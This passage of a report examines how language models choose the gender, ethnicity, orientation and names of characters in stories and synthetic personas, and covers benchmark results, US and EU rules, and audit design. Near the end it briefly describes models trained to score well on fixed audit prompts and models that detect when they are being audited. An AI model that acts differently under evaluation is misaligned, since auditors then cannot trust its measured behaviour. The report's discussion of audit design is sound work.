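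Perhaps fiction doesn't need to match real-world statistics. A novelist can write about ten women who run companies without misreporting anything, and Zheng and colleagues agree that no single invented character is an error. On this view, researchers should only describe the output, for example by counting the groups that appear or calculating the entropy of their shares, neither of which requires a comparator.

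This is convincing for one writer and one book, but less so for a model that supplies stories to millions of people. If the model almost never writes a certain kind of person as a doctor, such doctors will be nearly absent from all of those stories, although no author chose to leave them out. Tuchman used the term "symbolic annihilation" in 1978 for the mass media's treatment of women, and Zheng and colleagues cite it to explain why a pattern of absence can matter even when no single portrayal is wrong.

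Describing the distribution also isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to change it. Treating higher entropy as better still sets a target, because entropy is highest when every category has an equal share. If the developer of a widely used model doesn't choose a target, they release whatever distribution training produced.

### Right shares, wrong roles

A model can meet any of these targets and still write stereotypes. A set of classroom stories could include the right share of Latina girls and make nearly all of them the struggling student, as many stories from 2023 did with Maria. A stereotype can even increase a group's share. van der Linden and colleagues estimate that the four models they studied overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points compared with the US workforce, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. In the same profiles, Black workers were 9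 points below their share of the workforce and White workers were 31 points below theirs, so the lower White share did not benefit every minority.

Separate targets for gender and ethnicity also leave combinations of the two unspecified. Half of the characters could be women and 12% could be Black without any of them being Black women. Multiplying the two shares gives 6% Black women, but that is correct only if gender and ethnicity are unrelated in the population. Published data often don't include a better figure. The labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used do not report race and gender together for each occupation.

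Composition still matters, though, because portraying the few characters from some group well doesn't make up for its absence elsewhere.

### What AP-Bench measured

Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark AP-Bench on their resident target. Six models wrote stories and character sketches about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places. Half of the prompts did not mention demographic traits, and half required the model to state gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Each model wrote 30 texts for each combination of occupation, place, format and prompt type, for a total of 51,840 texts across the six models.

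A language model then recorded only the traits that each text stated. Measured against one author's labels for 432 texts, its average precision was 0.905 and its average recall was 0.945. The table shows the divergences for prompts that required the traits. The average divergences leave out gender because the population data record sex instead.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Sexual orientation | Average, resident target | Average, equal categories |
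|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.380 | 0.231 | 0.913 | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.564 | 0.244 | 0.854 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.336 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.264 | 0.933 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.574 | 0.344 | 0.901 | 0.606 | 0.536 |

Chance explains little of this. A model that matched the resident target exactly would still average about 0.03 because there are so few texts per combination, but the lowest average in the table is 0.508.

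Sexual orientation accounts for much of the distance. In the six places with data, between 94% and 98% of people are straight. In England and Wales, a model that made every character straight would score about 0.02, and one that made every character gay or lesbian would score about 0.94. Scores of 0.78 to 0.93 therefore mean that most of the characters with a stated orientation were not straight. Without sexual orientation, the averages would fall to between 0.31 and 0.46.

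An instruction to state a character's sexual orientation may suggest that there is something notable to state, so the results don't show that these models usually write gay characters. The prompts without the instruction can't show how often they do so otherwise, because the texts so rarely mention ethnicity, religion or orientation. For each of these traits, every model had no usable statement in at least half of the combinations of place, role and format. Only gender appeared often enough to score. Its divergence from the resident figures ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT-5.6, close to the 0.31 for an all-female cast.

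A separate experiment with 6,480 character sketches measured how much asking for traits changes the characters. Gemini made 79% of its characters women when the prompt asked for no traits, 48% when it asked only for gender and 67% when it asked for all four traits. For Qwen, the corresponding shares were 57%, 79% and 86%. Qwen ran on two services, which could explain some of its change, but Gemini ran on only one. The language of the prompt also made a difference in an earlier test with one DeepSeek model, where women were 68% of the characters with English prompts and 43% with Chinese ones.

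In AP-Bench, Zheng and colleagues kept the texts fixed and replaced the target based on residents with one that gives every category an equal share. Each model's average divergence fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, but the score for a single combination of trait, place, role and format moved by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, up in some cases and down in others. If a divergence below 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 counted as a pass, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations, weighted as in the averages, would switch between pass and fail. Among blends of the two targets, the texts came closest to one with about 60% to 70% of the weight on equal shares, so they match neither target well.

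### When the use supplies the target

The choice is much easier when the characters stand in for real people. Researchers and companies use *synthetic personas*, or profiles of invented people, to try out survey questions or predict how the public will react to a product. A set of personas is wrong if its makeup doesn't match that of the people it represents. Zheng and colleagues reject workforce figures as a target for ordinary stories, but those figures are the right standard for a simulated workforce.

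Even so, someone has to decide exactly which population the personas represent. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million Korean adults that the chip company NVIDIA released in April 2026. They divided the personas into 204 groups by sex, age and province, and measured the total variation distance from official figures:

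TVD = ½ Σ |persona share − official share|

The largest possible error in the share of any group that a user could define with those three traits was 1.81 percentage points when compared with the official register of residents for April 2026, and 0.56 points when compared with Korean nationals in the 2024 census. The personas were the same in both comparisons, but the register is newer and includes Koreans who live abroad. The difference matters because 1.81 points is the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people, while 0.56 points is that of a survey of about 30,000.

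The population also keeps changing after a dataset's release. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register itself changed by 1.60 points. Song and Hong conclude that the reference depends on which population a user wants to represent. For example, a simulated election poll needs to be compared with the registered electorate at the time of the poll.

Matching sex, age and province doesn't guarantee that a generated population combines other traits realistically. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the same personas with Korean labour statistics. Women are 39.5% of managers among the personas but 18.8% of real ones, and 29.3% of machine operators compared with 9.7%. In clerical, service and elementary jobs, where women are most common, their share among the personas is 8 to 12 percentage points too low. The sizes of these gaps depend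 on how Bae sorted 2,120 job titles into nine classes, but the overall pattern held after a manual review of the sorting. In the American version of the dataset, about half of the construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in reality.

NVIDIA used a statistical model to choose these jobs and other traits such as sex, and used a language model only to write the descriptions. According to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation, with no interactions between them. Bae treats the result as a failure of fidelity but doesn't judge its fairness, because the shares alone don't show whether they reflect a deliberate correction of stereotypes or a mistake. A cast in which 29% of machine operators are women might be exactly what an editor wanted for a collection of stories, but it would give misleading results in a simulated labour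 market.

Demographic accuracy doesn't ensure realistic opinions either. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated US presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the others, a language model either wrote a free description or added details such as income and occupation, then political views and leisure interests. A model then chose how each persona would vote.

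The simplest personas came closest to the real results. As the language model added more detail, the simulated vote moved further towards the Democrats, until the Democrats won every state in one simulation of the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, although the models had probably seen those results in training. All versions of the personas had the same ages, sexes, races and states, so a mismatch in those traits can't explain the drift.

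Longer descriptions were more positive, with words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this tone influenced the simulated opinions, but they did not test its effect separately. Most of the models they tested leaned left, but Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

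## Rules, standards and developers' practice

None of the main AI rules in the United States or the European Union sets what share of a model's fictional surgeons must be women, or limits how often it may reuse a character name such as Elara. Most rules on AI bias concern decisions about real people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Two American documents touch on who appears in a model's output, but one is voluntary and the other applies only to federal purchases.

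### A voluntary American guide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has come closest to describing the problem in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide usually called the Generative AI Profile. The guide treats harmful bias and homogenization as a single risk. Its main example of bias is that image generators underrepresent women, racial minorities and disabled people when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. The people in these images are invented, like characters in a story, so the guide covers characters left undescribed.

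NIST uses "homogenization" to mean output that is too uniform, such as pictures that keep repeating one style. The missing women are a different problem, which concerns who appears in the output and not how varied it is. NIST describes bias and homogenization as reinforcing each other, which is often true of names, although a developer can fix one without the other.

NIST suggests testing models with "counterfactual" prompts, which change one detail, as a name-swap audit does. It also suggests "low-context" prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys", which leave the person undescribed, as a generation audit does. The guide doesn't specify how often to run these prompts or what the results should be. Part of the difficulty, according to a footnote, is that calling a difference between groups harmful requires a baseline, and people disagree about the right one. NIST therefore concentrates on cases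 where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI, which is hard to show when the person is a fictional character.

The guide's future is uncertain. NIST wrote it under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later revoked. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework, which the guide supplements. NIST says in a notice on the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that it is revising the framework.

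### What the US government buys

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" applies to requests for factual information or analysis, so it doesn't cover a request for a story. The broader principle, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

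The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology, and includes in it the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". That wording could cover characters in a story, but the order's example is a model that changed the race or sex of real historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, much as Google's image generator had done in 2024.

Because the order's rule covers what developers do "intentionally", a model that makes nearly every chief executive a woman through some accident of training doesn't obviously break it. A developer that notices and retrains the model towards a chosen share has made a deliberate decision about representation, even if the result is fewer women. The order doesn't specify what share would count as neutral. A developer could defend the workforce share as accurate or an even split as impartial, and a federal buyer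 could disagree with either.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card (a developer's report on a model). Agencies may also ask for system prompts and for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is a pair of prompts on a political topic, and it doesn't mention invented characters. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

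The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since written a standard contract clause on AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking and adopted some suggestions from public comments. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October.

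GSA's June 2026 draft clause went further than the memo on testing. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, it would have let the government test a contractor's model at any time with undisclosed benchmarks. The contractor would have learned the method only if the government used the result against it. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists the unbiased AI principles among the disputed points. GSA changed the text before October, so the June wording shows what the government considered but may not match what binds contractors now.

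Following the NIST guide could make it harder for a developer to comply with the executive order. NIST suggests that developers look for bias in representation and reduce it, for example by re-sampling, which changes how often certain examples appear. A developer that did this so its model would write more surgeons as women might later have to convince a federal buyer that it hadn't manipulated representation. Measuring and publishing the share of women is consistent with both documents. The budget office's memo also lets agencies ask about any change a developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. That could include changes made for Europe, though European law currently gives developers little reason to make them.

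### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties concern systems that affect real people. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for these uses by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, a legal reference page. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help a company test hiring software, but it makes little difference to tests that use fictional characters, who have no personal data.

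Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude must keep technical documentation, which covers any methods they use to detect bias in their training data. They must show it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't see it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets out one way to meet these duties. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could examine the fictional characters its model writes as a possible risk to fundamental rights, but the code doesn't require this.

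A deadline for marking machine-generated content passed on 2 December 2026. Readers can learn from a mark that a model wrote a story, but not that thousands of other stories have a hero with the same name.

### What developers publish

The best-known bias tests that developers publish don't show how models fill in undescribed characters. OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in their 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. If the text doesn't reveal this, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can do well by declining to guess. A model writing a story about a surgeon has to choose who the surgeon is, so a good BBQ score doesn't predict its choice. OpenAI's research on first-person fairness doesn't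 measure that choice either, because it concerns users' names, not characters'.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to consider which way of responding would be best overall. It also warns against flattening the world's diversity. For the request "Write a story about a surgeon", this would mean considering the surgeons in all the resulting stories together, though the constitution doesn't suggest what the mix should be. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks for consistent responses across demographic groups, which name-swap audits test for but generation audits don't.

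In its 2023 documentation for DALL-E 3, OpenAI acknowledged that the image generator tended to show people who looked white, female and young. ChatGPT therefore rewrote prompts that left people undescribed, so that the pictures would show a more varied group. A similar statement about stories would be useful because it would identify the default, the correction and the requests that trigger the correction.

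None of these documents gives a distribution for characters in stories, but the companies may have policies they keep private. Google disclosed the tuning of its image generator only after the public complained. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, so readers could see an instruction there to vary names, but they couldn't see from the prompts whether a model had been trained to do so.

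Outsiders can partly separate these cases by running the same request in a company's app and through its developer interface, where the app's system prompt is absent. If only the app varies its names, the prompt or another feature of the app is probably responsible. If both do, the cause is more likely the model. Brzozowski and Chung set the temperature themselves, so they presumably used the developer interface, and an app prompt is unlikely to explain the decline of the name Elena Vasquez. Only Anthropic can say whether it intended that decline.

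### Publishing the defaults

The cheapest useful step would be for developers to publish the default distributions of each model version. A company could run 100 ordinary story requests 200 times each, then report the characters' genders, the most common names and the collision probability. Generating the 20,000 stories would cost about $210, assuming about 700 tokens per story and a price of $15 per million tokens. Checking how accurately software had classified the characters would probably cost more than generating the stories.

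If the share of women were near half and varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for requests of this kind would be about 3 points. For a change between two versions tested on the same 100 prompts, it would be only about 1 point. A company could therefore see before release that an update had replaced Elias with Elara and raised the share of women. It couldn't tell why from these figures, and if it chose its own prompts, it could leave out any that gave embarrassing results.

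Outside auditors could choose prompts that the company hadn't considered. They would need access to a fixed model version, since an unannounced update during the audit would mix results from two versions. They would also need to keep some prompts the same from year to year, or they couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

If audit prompts are fixed, developers may train models to do well on them, either deliberately or because the prompts end up in the training data. In the fine-tuning experiment by Jiang and colleagues, auditors who asked the model only for a person's gender would have judged the fine-tuning a success, although the gender split in the model's stories hardly changed.

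Keeping some prompts secret would help to expose a developer that had trained its model for the published ones. An auditor could write 100 prompts, publish a random half and keep the rest. With 200 stories per prompt and the same assumptions as above, chance alone would rarely make the two halves differ by more than about 6 points. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had trained for the published half. After each round, the auditor could release the secret prompts so that developers could check the work, and write new ones for the next round. GSA's June draft would have kept the whole method secret until a dispute, which would have protected the test but made its mistakes hard to find.

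Models may also detect an audit, as they usually did when Vohra and Ravikiran asked them about requests to rank job applicants. A plain request for a story is harder to identify as an audit because ordinary users make the same request.

### Targets, settings and questions

A published distribution shows what a model does, but not whether the developer wanted it. A stated target, with reasons, would show what the developer wanted. If a company aims for equal numbers of women and men and a new version makes 80% of its surgeons women, critics can point out that the company missed its own target, even if they disagree with that target.

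Stating a target costs little money, but companies have reason to stay silent because any figure will annoy people who prefer another, and a federal buyer might treat it as an ideological judgement. The executive order makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see, which should make a public target safer than a hidden one, although the order doesn't discuss fiction.

Settings would let people depart from the target. A novelist could ask for less common names, and a company that builds an application could set the mix of characters' genders for all its customers. But settings don't help people who never change them, and a default affects those people most.

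The model could instead ask the user who the surgeon should be. This would be a nuisance when the user just wants a bedtime story, and an application that generates 10,000 passages overnight has nobody to answer. Asking makes more sense when someone wants a whole set of characters or mentions an audience, such as a teacher who requests 30 word problems for a class. Even then, a user who replies "anyone" will get the model's default character. Settings and questions can't replace measurement because neither shows how the model behaves across all its users.

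### The case against regulating fiction

A law that required particular shares of characters to be of each gender or ethnicity would go much further than one that required disclosure. Officials would have to list the groups that count, choose a population to match and write exceptions for stories set in a convent or on an all-male submarine. Their choices would affect the drafts of every writer who used the model, whether or not the writer agreed with them.

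Official views in the United States can also change quickly. In July 2024, NIST listed the scarcity of women and minorities in generated images as an example of harmful bias. A year later, a presidential order described manipulating representation as part of a threat to reliable AI. If Congress had given the government power over fictional casts in 2024, the next administration would have inherited it.

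The strongest reply is that fiction from these models is already shaped centrally, because a few companies set the defaults for everyone. Disclosure answers this better than quotas do, since it lets people see and criticise those defaults without dictating what a story contains. But once the figures are public, buyers and politicians will rank companies by them, and developers may drift towards whichever mix of characters attracts the fewest complaints. This risk is a much better reason to avoid setting a pass mark than to keep the figures secret.

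### A publisher of school reading books

Suppose a publisher uses a language model to write 400 short passages for eight-year-olds, each with one main character. Almost none of the rules above would affect the publisher. The executive order covers models that federal agencies buy, not books that a local school buys. In the EU, software that grades pupils' reading would count as high-risk from December 2027, but software that only writes the passages would not.

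Using the model's defaults would be a poor choice. If the model repeated names as much as the average model tested by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a pupil who read 20 passages would meet the most common name about four times. Figures from the developer could help the publisher choose a model, but the publisher would still have to count the characters in its own passages, because its instructions about reading age and subject could change the results.

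Because the publisher knows its readers, it can set its own target, such as 200 girls and 200 boys. Before generating anything, the editors should set aside passages whose subject determines the character, such as those about real historical figures, and count them towards the totals. Software can then use a shuffled list to assign the remaining girls and boys to passages. Tossing a coin for each passage would be less reliable, since 400 tosses can easily give from about 180 to 220 girls.

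The editors can also supply the names themselves, use each one no more than twice, and ask people from the communities the names suggest how they come across. They will be reading all 400 passages anyway, so they could catch stereotyped roles with little extra work by noting who leads, who helps and who struggles. If the publisher switches to a new model version, it should repeat the count.

A teacher who generates one passage in a chatbot can't do any of this, but can name the character in the prompt. Alternatively, the chatbot can ask the teacher whether the names should suit the class.
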